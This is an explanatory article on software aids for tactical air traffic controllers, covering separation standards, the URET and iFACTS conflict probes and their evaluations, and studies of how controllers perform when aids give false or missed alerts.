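# AI decision aids for tactical air traffic control

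## How controllers separate aircraft and where software can help

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and moves them in good order between airports. Tactical controllers do the minute-by-minute work. Each watches a radar display and tells pilots in one piece of airspace, by radio or data link message, what level, heading or speed to fly. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) traces attempts to automate this job back more than five decades. The programs range from hand-written rules through optimisation to machine learning, and researchers now call all of them "AI". *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts rules-based programs among its "AI agents". Both research groups include staff of NATS, the air navigation service provider (the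 organisation that runs air traffic control) for the United Kingdom.

### Sectors, controllers and clearances

Controllers work in sectors, blocks of airspace with a floor, a ceiling and sides. The London Area Control Centre handles en route aircraft, those climbing, cruising or descending between airports. Its airspace has 32 basic sectors. Staff merge neighbouring sectors when traffic is light and split them again as it builds. According to Pepper and colleagues, between 5 and 15 merged sectors are usually open at any time.

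One tactical controller normally runs each open sector, often with a planning controller alongside. The tactical controller talks to the pilots. The planning controller looks further ahead and agrees with neighbouring sectors how each aircraft will enter and leave. In the United States these are the "radar" and "radar associate" positions. But under the staffing rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the country's regulator and air navigation service provider, there are "no absolute divisions of responsibilities" within a sector team. The FAA's *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities* lists "ensure separation" first among the duties of both positions.

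Controllers direct aircraft by issuing clearances. The FAA's *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation* defines a clearance as an authorisation to proceed under specified conditions in controlled airspace, given to prevent collisions between known aircraft. The pilot in command keeps final authority over the aircraft's operation. Pepper and colleagues list only eleven kinds of clearance in common use at the London centre, such as "fly heading", "climb now", "route direct to" a named point, a change of speed, and "contact another frequency".

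Choosing among the possible instructions is the hard part. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* that controllers usually give headings in steps of five degrees, and that there are about 20 levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. With 72 headings and about 20 levels available, a controller giving each of two aircraft one heading and one level has about two million combinations to choose from. Nearly all of them are useless or silly, and a trained controller considers perhaps a handful.

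### Separation standards, conflicts and losses of separation

The separation standard is the minimum distance that controllers must keep between aircraft. En route, it is typically 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. A breach occurs only when both distances are too small at once, so one aircraft may pass directly over another if they are at least 1,000 feet apart vertically, and two may fly at the same level if they stay at least 5 nautical miles apart.

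The figures depend on location and equipment. The table gives the main American ones, from the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* and *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification*. A flight level (FL) is an altitude in hundreds of feet, measured using a standard pressure setting that all aircraft share, so FL 410 is about 41,000 feet.

| Situation | Minimum |
|---|---|
| En route, below FL 600 | 5 miles |
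| En route, at or above FL 600 | 10 miles |
| Near an airport, less than 40 miles from a single radar antenna | 3 miles |
| Final approach, within 10 nautical miles of the runway, under set conditions | 2.5 nautical miles |
| Vertical, up to and including FL 410 | 1,000 feet |
| Vertical, above FL 410, with some exceptions | 2,000 feet |

To use the 2.5-mile spacing near a runway, an airport must, among other things, have documented that landing aircraft occupy the runway for 50 seconds or less on average, because the next arrival needs it empty. Wake turbulence, the disturbed air behind an aircraft, often requires more spacing than the radar minimum. One FAA rule requires 6 miles between a heavy aircraft and a small one landing behind it on the same runway. Landing order therefore affects how many aircraft can land in an hour.

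EUROCONTROL (2017), the European intergovernmental organisation for air navigation, defines a conflict as a convergence of aircraft in space and time that constitutes a predicted violation of the separation minima. A loss of separation is the violation itself. Suppose two jets fly head-on at the same level, each at 450 knots over the ground, so that they close at 15 nautical miles a minute. When they are 80 miles apart they are in conflict, and a controller has five minutes before the gap shrinks to 5 miles and separation is lost. If nobody acts, the jets meet 20 seconds after that.

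Most predictions are less certain than this one. Pepper and colleagues list the things that make an aircraft's path hard to predict from the ground: its mass, the airline's operating procedures, the pilot's intentions and timing, and the local wind. Two aircraft of the same type may climb at different rates. The further ahead anyone looks, the larger the share of predicted conflicts that will turn out to be harmless, and the greater the chance of missing a real one.

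### One flight through a sector

Take a flight with the call sign BAW123 that enters a sector at 30,000 feet and has to leave it at 36,000. Another aircraft, AEU666, will cross its route at 34,000 feet. (The call signs come from training diagrams in Carvell and colleagues; the levels are only for illustration.)

Before BAW123 arrives, controllers in the two sectors agree on a "coordination", which sets the level, point and estimated time of the handover. The receiving team accepts the flight, the previous controller tells the pilot to change frequency, and BAW123 calls in. By then the team should already have looked for conflicts by comparing the radar picture with the flight strips, which are paper or electronic records of each aircraft's details and the instructions it has received. In this case they find that BAW123's climb to 36,000 feet passes through AEU666's level near the point where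 their routes cross.

The controller next plans how to keep the two aircraft apart. The controller could hold BAW123 below AEU666 until they have crossed, or turn AEU666 so that it passes behind BAW123. Either choice may disturb a third aircraft, and BAW123 must still reach 36,000 feet by the agreed point. The controller then gives the instruction by radio, listens to the pilot read it back, and enters it into the computer system.

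After giving an instruction, the controller has to check that the aircraft follows it. In EUROCONTROL's control loop, the flight crew must receive the instruction, accept it, reset the autopilot or fly the change by hand, and check the result, while the controller watches for progress on radar. Each step adds a delay and a chance of error. Once BAW123 is at its agreed level and clear of other traffic, the controller hands it over by telling the pilot to call the next sector. Meanwhile, every other aircraft in the sector is at some stage of the same sequence.

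### Why controllers "ensure" separation

The controller could handle BAW123 more quickly by clearing it straight to 36,000 feet, expecting it to be well above AEU666 by the time they cross, and stepping in if the climb is slow. NATS teaches its trainees to avoid this. According to Carvell and colleagues, the taught method aims to keep the minima satisfied even "if no further instructions are issued".

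For BAW123, that means a first clearance to 33,000 feet, 1,000 feet below AEU666. If the radio then fails, or an emergency elsewhere takes up the controller's attention, BAW123 levels off and the two aircraft cross safely. Otherwise, the controller clears BAW123 for the rest of its climb after they cross. The controller can instead turn AEU666 behind BAW123 first, then give BAW123 its full climb. These safer clearances usually mean some minutes at a less efficient level or a slightly longer route, and sometimes an extra radio call.

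Software designers can turn the principle into a test. Agent Mallard, the rules-based program that Kent and colleagues outline, is meant to simulate every candidate plan before using it. One simulated case is a 15-minute loss of communication, in which all aircraft continue on their last clearance. A plan that breaks separation in that case is unacceptable, even if it works well when communication is normal.

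A program that gives or proposes clearances could keep every pair of aircraft 5 miles apart with a stream of small, well-timed corrections, and finish a simulation without a loss of separation. A controller would still call it unsafe, because at many moments safety depended on the next correction arriving. Counting losses of separation is necessary, but it misses a good part of what controllers mean by safe. It also leaves out planning, coordination, communication, the handling of aircraft and "human factors", which NATS instructors grade in trainees alongside safety.

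### Layers of protection

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, divides collision prevention into three layers, which EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) sets out. The first, strategic conflict management, covers route design and the regulation of traffic flow, so that no sector receives more aircraft than its controllers can handle. Metering helps with this by assigning times at which aircraft should cross given points. The second layer, separation provision, is the controller's job. The third, collision avoidance, is for cases in which the first two have failed.

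Software is used in all three layers, and the tools are easiest to tell apart by their look-ahead time. Within separation provision, the main tool is the conflict probe, which predicts trajectories and lists conflicts minutes ahead, early enough for a small change to resolve them. European documents distinguish medium-term conflict detection from a tactical controller tool. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Improved Performance in the Provision of Separation* (2019), from the European Union's air traffic research programme, covers both, as well as software that checks whether aircraft are following their clearances.

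Short-term conflict alert gives much less warning, two minutes at most. The head-on jets in the earlier example would be 35 miles apart when it went off. According to EUROCONTROL, the alert is useful because people look for information that fits what they have already decided, so a controller can overlook a conflict that is plainly visible on the screen. The alert runs on separate logic and draws the controller's attention to the two aircraft. Its designers have to balance late or missing warnings against nuisance alerts, which are correct by the program's rules but of no use to the controller. EUROCONTROL accepts in its guidelines that the alert will not catch every conflict in time.

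EUROCONTROL also clearly distinguishes these "safety nets" from decision support tools. A safety net exists only to add safety and does not change how the controller works, and providers must ignore it when they calculate how many aircraft a sector can take. A decision support tool is supposed to improve performance more broadly, often by letting a controller handle more traffic, and it may change how the controller works. Its failures are harder to manage because, if a provider has relied on the tool to raise the traffic in a sector, the controller may have more aircraft than is comfortable when the tool stops or gets something wrong.

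The last layer is a cockpit system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which at least 25,000 aircraft carry. It tracks nearby aircraft by their transponder replies, without relying on ground equipment. It can issue a "resolution advisory", which gives the pilot a range of vertical speeds that will avoid the other aircraft. If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate complementary manoeuvres over a data link. Once a pilot reports such a manoeuvre, ICAO rules forbid the controller from trying to change the aircraft's path.

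The term "advisory" can be confusing because it has two meanings. In a controller's decision aid, an advisory is a clearance or plan that software proposes and the controller may accept or reject. A resolution advisory is in effect a command, which goes to the pilot in an emergency without involving the controller.

### What software can take over

A tool's look-ahead time is a poor guide to how much of the job it does. The usual reference for that is *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which splits a task into four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree.

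| Function | In the controller's work | Software that can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Gather positions, levels and flight plans | Radar tracking, flight data displays |
| Information analysis | Predict paths and find conflicts | Conflict probes, short-term conflict alert |
| Decision and action selection | Propose clearances and choose one | Conflict resolution and scheduling programs |
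| Action implementation | Send the clearance to the aircraft | Automatic transmission by data link |

Proposing an action and deciding on it fall under the same function and differ in their degree of automation. The model uses a ten-step scale based on earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank. At step one, the computer offers no help. At step four it suggests one course of action, and at step five it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At step six the person has a limited time to object before the computer acts. At step seven it acts first and reports afterwards, and at step ten it acts without consulting or informing the person. An advisory that a controller reads and then speaks over the radio is at step four. If one click both accepts the advisory and transmits it, the tool is at step five, although the screen may look much the same. Aviation regulators have since written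 their own scales for AI.

Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation doesn't only replace some of people's work but also changes what they do. A controller with a conflict probe has a list to check as well as a radar picture to scan, and may scan the radar less over time.

Most conflict tools in daily use only provide analysis, including iFACTS in Britain and, in the United States, the En Route Decision Support Tool (EDST), which replaced an earlier conflict probe called URET. Carvell and colleagues go further, saying that current tools identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths "without offering suggestions of what actions to take", and that no system in operation automates the controller's decisions. This seems right for conflict tools but is too broad for air traffic control as a whole, since arrival schedulers have long proposed landing orders and times. Ordering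 a queue of arrivals is a narrower problem than choosing a clearance for one aircraft, which depends on every other aircraft nearby and has to stay safe even if the controller gives that aircraft no further instructions.

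## Conflict detection tools in daily use: URET and iFACTS

American en route controllers began daily use of a conflict probe called the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) in 1997, and their current system includes its functions. NATS introduced a similar tool, iFACTS (interim Future Area Control Tools Support), at its Swanwick control centre in southern England at the end of 2011. Both are rule-based programs that calculate flight paths from explicit models of aircraft and weather. In Europe, what they do is usually called medium-term conflict detection.

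### How a conflict probe works

A conflict probe starts by predicting where each aircraft will be. Bolic and Hansen (2002), in *Assessing URET Benefits for Airspace Users*, describe how URET did this. It converted the route in the flight plan into a series of coordinates and adjusted it for local rules, such as preferred routes and altitude restrictions. It then used the aircraft's planned speed, the performance of its type, and the forecast wind, temperature and air pressure to estimate when the aircraft would reach each point and at what altitude.

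URET continually compared each aircraft's predicted trajectory with its radar track. Each aircraft had a "conformance bound", a maximum deviation from the predicted position that depended on the aircraft's navigation equipment. When an aircraft went outside its bound, URET built a new trajectory from the observed position, speed and course, and checked again for conflicts.

The check itself compares aircraft in pairs. For two aircraft in straight, steady flight, let r be the position of the second relative to the first, and v its velocity relative to the first. The time until they are closest, t*, and the distance between them at that moment, d, are:

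t* = −(r·v)/|v|²

d = |r + v t*|

A negative t* means the aircraft are already moving apart. The pair is in conflict if t* is positive, d is less than the horizontal standard, and the aircraft's levels are too close at that time.

Suppose aircraft A is 40 nautical miles west of the point where two routes cross and is flying east. Aircraft B is at the same level, 44 miles south of the point, and is flying north. Both fly at 480 knots, which is 8 miles a minute. B is 40 miles east and 44 miles south of A, so r = (40, −44). Subtracting A's velocity from B's gives v = (−8, 8). Then r·v = −672 and |v|² = 128, so the closest approach comes at t* = 5.25 minutes. At that time A is 2 miles past the crossing point and B is 2 miles short of it, so they are about 2.8 miles apart. This is a conflict because the separation standard is 5 miles. The gap would fall below 5 miles about 22 seconds before the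 closest approach, so the controller has a little under five minutes to act.

Real flights turn at waypoints and change level, so a probe has to repeat the calculation for each straight segment of the two trajectories, or compare positions at short intervals.

### Why the buffer grows with look-ahead time

The calculation is exact, but it uses inexact speeds and winds. If the assumed speed is wrong by 10 knots, the aircraft will be 0.8 miles from its predicted position after five minutes and 3.3 miles from it after 20 minutes (10 × 20/60).

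If the same two aircraft start further back, with A 160 miles from the crossing point and B 170, the formulas give a closest approach of 7.1 miles after about 20 minutes, which is no conflict. But if B is flying 10 knots faster than the program assumes, the two will pass 4.7 miles apart. To catch this case, the probe needs a buffer of more than 2 miles on top of the standard, but it will then also flag pairs that would have passed 7 miles apart. Prediction errors accumulate with time, so the buffer has to grow with the look-ahead time, and a larger buffer flags more harmless pairs. A buffer that is too small misses real conflicts. Both false alerts and missed conflicts can affect how much controllers rely on the tool.

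URET used the conformance bounds as its buffer and showed conflicts between aircraft in two colours. A red alert meant that the aircraft would come too close if both flew exactly as predicted. A yellow alert meant that they would come too close only if they strayed from their predicted positions, within the bounds. A blue alert marked a conflict with restricted airspace. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) approved of the two-level design because it gave controllers some indication of how certain the prediction was.

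URET looked up to 20 minutes ahead for conflicts between aircraft. It delayed showing the less likely ones because many disappeared when it updated the trajectories. It sent each alert to the sector where the conflict would begin. *Analysis for Enabling Benefits at User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) Field Sites* (Walker, 2004) reports an average warning time of about 12 minutes.

To resolve the conflict, a controller could then use "trial planning", entering a possible change of route, level or speed. The program built a trajectory for the change and ran the same check. If the trial was free of conflicts, the controller could send it to the centre's main computer as a flight plan amendment, but someone still had to tell the pilot.

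### From AERA to URET

The FAA had originally wanted much more. *The AERA Concept* (FAA, 1981) described a system called AERA, originally short for Automated En Route Air Traffic Control, that would project flight plans 10 to 30 minutes ahead, find conflicts, and choose resolutions that disturbed the flight plans as little as possible. It would then send clearances to aircraft by data link or synthesised voice and monitor whether the aircraft complied. The controller would be "the manager of AERA", stepping in where algorithms were unreliable. The system would also continually generate backup clearances and store them at neighbouring facilities in case a centre failed.

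The FAA's case for AERA was partly about fuel. Controllers could not coordinate every flight individually, so procedures kept whole streams of traffic apart, even where few aircraft would have come into conflict. Until shortly before, flights from New York's La Guardia airport to Washington had been limited to 16,000–17,000 feet instead of the preferred 24,000–26,000, and burned 7 to 8 percent more fuel as a result. For one restricted altitude in the Northeast, the FAA team calculated that lifting the restriction would produce a potential conflict only one percent of the time. A computer that could find and resolve those few conflicts would make the restriction unnecessary.

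Lipps and Swedish (1983), in *Operational and Functional Description of the AERA Packages*, divided the work into six packages to be developed gradually. The most ambitious version, AERA 3, depended on a new computer platform, the Advanced Automation System, which Congress cancelled in 1994. Nelson worked on the programme as an engineer at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor. The memoir *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan* (Nelson, 2024) reports no clear consensus among those involved about what went wrong. Nelson recalls that the platform's benefits exceeded its costs on paper. But airlines would have received much of the benefit, and in a passage that Domogala quotes in *Back To The Future*, an article for the international controllers' federation, Nelson says modernisation would not save "real budget money". Domogala adds that the planners had underestimated the need for human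 controllers as a backup.

In January 1995 the FAA asked MITRE for only a conflict probe. MITRE built URET from the AERA laboratory prototype and installed it at the Indianapolis en route centre a year later. The first version displayed conflicts only when someone asked for them. Controllers tested it in teams of three, and at first the third member, who operated URET, was not allowed to tell the other two what it had found. Continuous probing began in May 1996.

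URET was less ambitious than even the stopgaps the FAA had considered in 1981. One of those would have worked out resolutions to conflicts, though the controller would still have issued every clearance. URET detected conflicts and left the controller to resolve them. The National Research Council saw an advantage in this, because controllers could hardly place too much trust in automated solutions if the program offered none, and they would keep practising finding their own.

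European researchers also moved away from full automation. EUROCONTROL's ARC2000 project had aimed to resolve conflicts fully automatically, but efficient algorithms proved difficult to develop. Its successor, the Highly Interactive Problem Solver, showed the regions an aircraft had to avoid as coloured "blobs" and let the controller drag the flight path clear of them. In 1995, 32 controllers from eight organisations tried it in Britain as part of a larger set of tools. They were enthusiastic about the display, and the tools seemed to move some workload from the tactical to the planning controller. However, the team's total workload went up, and the expected gain in controllers' awareness of the traffic did not appear.

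### What controllers did with URET

The FAA bought a production version of URET from Lockheed Martin under a $204 million contract, according to Aviation Today (2002). URET went into service at six centres between December 2001 and April 2002, and AIN's *URET Comes Online at En Route Centers* (2006) reported it in use at all 20 centres by the end of 2006.

MITRE staff visited the centres in 2003 and 2004 to see how controllers were using URET. Walker's report on the visits is a developer's account and is favourable overall, but it includes criticism. Controllers liked the electronic list of aircraft, which replaced most paper flight strips, and the ability to enter a more direct route with a few clicks. Many did not pay systematic attention to the conflict alerts. Some found the warnings too early to be useful. The list showed that an aircraft was in conflict, but not with which other aircraft.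 Other controllers took pride in knowing their own sector and did not think they needed the alerts. The training did not always help. One passage warned that a controller "should not get carried away with Trial Planning every solution".

Outside researchers at San Jose State University, funded by the FAA, found much the same. In *Adaptation and adoption of technologies*, Corker, Howard and Mooij (2005) report observing 192 controllers in 18 sectors at four centres for just over 48 hours. URET produced between 8 and 24 alerts in an average hour, but controllers used the tool to examine only eight alerts in the whole period. Even at the lower rate there would have been nearly 400 alerts, so controllers examined about 2 percent at most. They may have glanced at others and dealt with them in their heads, which an observer could not count.

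The controllers' main explanation was false alarms. These were worst in sectors where many aircraft were climbing or descending, and increased with traffic because controllers in busy periods turned aircraft off their routes for a few minutes and often did not enter the temporary heading into the computer. URET then predicted conflicts from out-of-date information, while the controller knew that the aircraft would be back on its route in time. The probe was therefore least useful when the controller was busiest. Alerts were also least reliable in the sectors where they might have helped most, since earlier research had linked sectors with many level changes to more controller errors.

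This finding need not contradict *User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) Benefits During Free Flight Phase 1* (Celio, Walker and McFarland, 2000), which reports that less than 1 percent of the problem reports controllers filed on the MITRE prototype concerned false alerts and about 10 percent concerned missed ones. Controllers filed these reports when they thought the software was faulty. An alert that arose because nobody had entered a heading was correct by the program's rules, so a controller had little reason to report it. The share of complaints is therefore a very poor measure of the share of alerts that were false.

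URET also changed staffing, which its designers had not expected. They had built it for the radar associate, the planning member of the team. Because the electronic list removed so much of the work with paper strips, supervisors staffed more sectors with a single controller, and for longer. That controller had little time to check a separate screen of predictions up to 20 minutes ahead. Corker and colleagues never saw a controller working alone use URET to evaluate a route.

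### Safety and savings

MITRE's main safety evidence came from 37 past "operational errors" (the FAA's term for losses of separation caused by the control system) at Indianapolis and Memphis. Walker reports that, where the main computer had supplied reliable data, URET gave an average warning of seven minutes, compared with about two for the short-term conflict alert. This is good evidence that the prediction was available early enough, but it does not show that a controller would have acted on it. Observations from the same years suggest that many would not have looked.

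Corker and colleagues examined error reports from four centres between 1999 and 2002 and found no systematic rise or fall in reported errors when URET was introduced. Some reports did cite URET as a cause, most often because a controller had lost sight of an aircraft's entry when the list re-sorted. About half of the users avoided this by sorting the list by call sign, but that put flights of the same airline next to each other, where they were easier to confuse. The controllers' union had negotiated limited immunity for errors during URET's introduction, which may have affected how often people named the tool as a cause.

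Walker cites an FAA estimate that URET saved airlines 60,000 nautical miles a day at its first ten centres, and projects savings of about $230 million a year with nationwide use. The FAA compared the number of route changes before and after URET arrived, and multiplied the increase by 4.5 miles, the average saving per change. This method credits URET with the entire increase. MITRE's earlier estimate for the same ten centres was 13.1 million miles a year, compared with the FAA's 21.6 million.

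Bolic and Hansen, at the University of California, Berkeley, had already pointed to a problem with measures of this kind. Between May 1999 and May 2000, the distance saved by route changes rose from about 500 to more than 4,000 miles a day at each of the two prototype centres. Over the same year, the extra distance that aircraft flew compared with a straight line across the centre rose slightly at both, when it should have fallen. At Indianapolis, it went from about 5.5 to 5.8 miles per flight. One possible explanation is that controllers began to record shortcuts they had previously given only by radio, after URET became able to send changes directly to the main computer in July 1999.

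For their own estimate, Bolic and Hansen compared flights that crossed URET airspace with flights elsewhere, before and after the tool was introduced, to separate its effect from nationwide changes. They looked at total flight time, including delay before departure. Time in the air fell by 0.2 to 0.5 minutes per flight in one analysis and did not change significantly in the other. Departure delay fell by more, between 0.5 and 3 minutes. Controllers with URET may have needed fewer restrictions on incoming traffic, which would have kept fewer flights waiting on the ground. But departure delay also depends on weather and airport conditions, and a comparison group can only partly correct for those. The result gives some support to the claim that URET helped airlines, though hardly through the shorter routes assumed in the official estimates. Bolic and Hansen also found "little evidence" that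 controllers could handle more traffic with it.

*Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), had raised a more basic concern before the national purchase. It noted that URET's accuracy figures came from only two centres and that nobody had independently validated them. The FAA accepted that this was a technical risk.

### URET inside ERAM

The FAA has since replaced the main computers at its en route centres with En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM). AIN's *FAA Declares New En Route Automation System Is Operational* (2015) reported that ERAM was in use at all 20 centres after 13 years of development. URET's successor, EDST, is part of ERAM. The FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, part of the rules for controllers, describes the same functions as URET had: trajectory prediction, detection of conflicts with aircraft and airspace, trial planning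 and flight data management.

Under the rules, controllers are to "actively scan" the tool for alerts and evaluate each one. An earlier version of the FAA chapter gave the same instruction for URET, so the low use that both research teams saw was not what the FAA intended. Their observations date from 2004 and earlier, and may not describe how controllers use EDST.

### iFACTS at Swanwick

NATS built iFACTS from its own research. FlightGlobal's *NATS demonstrates support system that can check for potential conflicts* described a demonstration of the tool, which could check for conflicts up to 18 minutes ahead. At the time, NATS billed it as "the biggest change in air traffic control since radar" and planned to introduce it in the quiet season of 2008–9, but did so about three years later.

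According to NATS's *Automation and ATC* (2015), iFACTS predicts trajectories from radar, weather data, a model of aircraft behaviour and the controller's own inputs. The displays show the predicted separation for a new level, heading or speed before the controller issues the instruction. In the earlier example, a controller could test a lower level for B, or a turn behind A, before speaking to either pilot. The tool also monitors conformance, warning the controller when an aircraft is not following its expected path.

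Controllers enter their instructions into iFACTS, so it has the current heading of every aircraft and should not raise alerts about turns that the controller has already instructed, as URET did. The controller has to enter each instruction promptly, because a missing entry makes the prediction wrong. iFACTS also lets controllers check an instruction moments before giving it, whereas URET's designers meant trial planning for a colleague who would pass on a recommendation.

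Controllers used to work mainly by hand, with paper strips and a mental picture of the traffic. NATS says iFACTS has greatly changed this, and that controllers now spend more of their effort on planned decisions that the tools support. NATS also credits iFACTS with more capacity, fewer delays and lower carbon emissions, and with a significant improvement in safety in its first year.

These are an operator's claims about its own product, and NATS gives no figures to support them. One year is also a short time to judge safety at a centre that, by NATS's account, already had an excellent record. If losses of separation are rare, a few more or fewer can look like a trend. No study of iFACTS comparable to the Berkeley and San Jose studies of URET seems to have been published. The tool plausibly increased capacity, since testing an instruction on screen should take less effort than projecting it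 mentally, but the size of the effect is unclear.

### Do any of these tools propose a resolution?

EDST and iFACTS both predict conflicts and test changes that the controller thinks of, but as of 2026 neither is known to propose resolutions in operation. MITRE designed an extension for URET called Problem Analysis, Resolution and Ranking (PARR), which would have offered a ranked list of solutions as trial plans. Aviation Today's *PARR Resolving Problems Strategically* (2003) described how it could also route aircraft around severe weather while avoiding other traffic. The FAA's description of EDST mentions no such function.

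Other European centres are in a similar position. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, the current aids at its Maastricht centre only detect conflicts, and a future system is meant to propose solutions. NATS wrote in June 2026 that its controllers' tools at Swanwick were still evolving and that prototypes were the way to develop further automation safely.

The distinction between testing and proposing is not always clear, however. The European plan for tactical controllers' tools, in the eATM Portal's *ER ATC 157*, includes a display of available and occupied levels. If an aircraft needs to climb and the display shows one free level, that is in effect a suggestion. But the software has not compared that level with a turn or a change of speed, or assessed the effect on the next sector.

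## How controllers perform when a conflict aid is wrong

Controllers who used URET did not examine most of its alerts, largely because they expected them to be false. A false alert flags two aircraft that would have passed each other safely. Researchers have worried at least as much that controllers will trust an aid too much and overlook a conflict it fails to flag (a missed alert).

### Why a good probe can give mostly false alerts

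Very few of the aircraft pairs that a probe checks are in conflict. If 5 of 1,000 pairs are, a probe that catches all 5 and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 995 gives 5 real alerts and about 20 false ones. Only one alert in five is real, even though the probe classified 98 percent of the pairs correctly.

This is known as the base-rate problem. If p is the share of pairs in conflict, h the share of conflicts that the probe catches, and f the share of harmless pairs that it flags, the share of alerts that are real is:

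ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

The result depends heavily on p, which designers cannot change. With one conflict per 1,000 pairs instead of five, the same probe gives about 20 false alerts for each real one.

Designers can reduce f by narrowing the buffer around each aircraft, but this usually lowers h as well. Suppose f falls to 0.5 percent and the probe misses one of the five conflicts. It then gives about nine alerts, of which four are real. Controllers have a much better reason to look at each alert, but they get no alert for one pair of aircraft heading for a loss of separation.

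### Experiments with unreliable aids

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulator under "free flight", a concept in which pilots and controllers share decisions about separation. In one experiment, where the conflict aid worked reliably, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with the aid than without it.

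In the other experiment, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it. Controllers faced the same conflict with and without the aid, so its difficulty cannot explain the difference. But the result does not show that an imperfect aid does more harm than good over a whole shift.

Whether a conflict aid is worth having depends on how often it fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that controllers working alone spot 90 percent of conflicts in good time. With the aid, they deal with 99 percent of the conflicts it flags but spot only half of those it misses. The aid is then worth having if it flags more than about 82 percent of conflicts. This assumes that the conflicts it misses are no harder to spot than the rest. If they are harder, for example because an aircraft climbed unexpectedly, controllers would also have missed more of them without the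 aid, so the aid does less harm than the calculation implies.

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, compared two kinds of imperfect aid, one that tended to miss conflicts and one that tended to give false alerts. Some aircraft in their simulation manoeuvred freely, and controllers were not responsible for them. With a reliable aid, controllers detected conflicts better and sooner than without one. With either imperfect aid, performance on this main task fell significantly.

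Misses seemed to harm performance somewhat more than false alerts, though Rovira and Parasuraman describe the difference only as a marginal trend. This is plausible, because a controller can often dismiss a false alert with a quick look at the radar but has to search unprompted to find a conflict the aid missed. Controllers also felt more confident of managing without the aid when it was imperfect than when it was reliable. They had apparently noticed its faults, but their performance still dropped. Their trust ratings and their eye movements towards the freely manoeuvring aircraft did not differ.

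The usual explanation for missed conflicts is complacency, which in this literature means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, finds that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A controller with a conflict aid and a busy radio frequency has a good reason to spend less time searching for conflicts, and on most days this does no harm.

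The review's account may also explain an older result that seems to contradict it. In an FAA Office of Aerospace Medicine technical report, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had people monitor simulated traffic with a computer aid that occasionally failed to detect a conflict. They expected these participants to be less alert and worse at detecting the missed conflicts than people without an aid, but the results did not support this, perhaps because the monitoring task was simple and participants had little to distract them.

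Controllers may also lose track of the traffic when software does more of the work. *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness* describes the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who have been relying on automation do the task less well after it fails than people who have been doing it by hand all along. The main suspected cause is a loss of situation awareness, meaning knowledge of where the aircraft are, what they are doing and what they will do next. Controllers who compare two flights' levels and routes themselves will remember something about both, which those who have only seen an empty alert list may not.

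On this view, the risk should grow with the share of the task that the software performs. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is, because more automation helps more when it is correct and hurts more when it fails. Software that also resolves conflicts, as in NASA's trials, would then leave the controller with more to reconstruct after a failure than a conflict probe, which only detects them.

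Even so, an aid that sometimes fails can be useful. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* reports an experiment with 24 participants in which an imperfect aid that proposed resolutions still improved performance and reduced workload. This fits the other experiments if most of the aid's advice was sound, because average performance can rise even though people do worse in the few cases the aid gets wrong. Those cases matter a great deal in air traffic control, and average performance is a poor measure of them.

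No comparable study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have examined whether working controllers rely too much on machine-learning aids. The older results probably carry over in part, since an empty conflict list gives a controller the same reason to stop searching whatever method produced it. But a learned model's failures may be harder to anticipate than those of URET, whose users could work out that a missing heading entry would cause a false alert.

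### Do false alerts make controllers ignore real ones?

Laboratory work gives some reason to expect a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have heard many false alerts respond late or not at all to a real one. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task that resembled flying while a display warned them of nearby traffic. As the alerts became more prone to error, the students complied with them less and got better at the tracking task, presumably because they had stopped attending to the warnings.

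Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for the effect in real traffic in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009). They did so because some investigators had partly blamed the effect for aircraft collisions, according to the same team's journal article, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009). They collected radar tracks around 497 short-term conflict alerts at five American facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed its path in response, how long the response took, and whether a loss of separation followed.

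Wickens and colleagues found that 47 percent of the conflict alerts they studied were false, but saw no sign of a cry-wolf effect. Facilities with higher false-alert rates did not have more ignored or delayed responses to true alerts, nor more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

This is reassuring about the alert as controllers were then using it, but with only five facilities, a modest effect could easily go undetected. The early responses also limit the conclusion. A controller who turns an aircraft before the alert goes off is responding to the radar picture, so such cases are weak evidence of what the controller would do if the alert were the first sign of trouble.

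The finding also does not contradict the experiments on missed conflicts. Wickens and colleagues started from alerts that had occurred, so a conflict that the system missed could not be in their sample. Their study could find distrust of alerts but not over-reliance on them. The two settings differ in other ways too:

- Controllers in ordinary operations have given most of the clearances themselves and know what each aircraft is about to do. In simulated free flight they have less of this knowledge, and more need of the aid.
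- An experimenter has to make the aid fail within a session. In a control centre, a serious miss may be so rare that a few hundred recorded events would not include one.
- Responding to a short-term alert is urgent. An alert from a probe may concern aircraft that are still 12 minutes from a conflict, and a busy controller can reasonably leave it for later.

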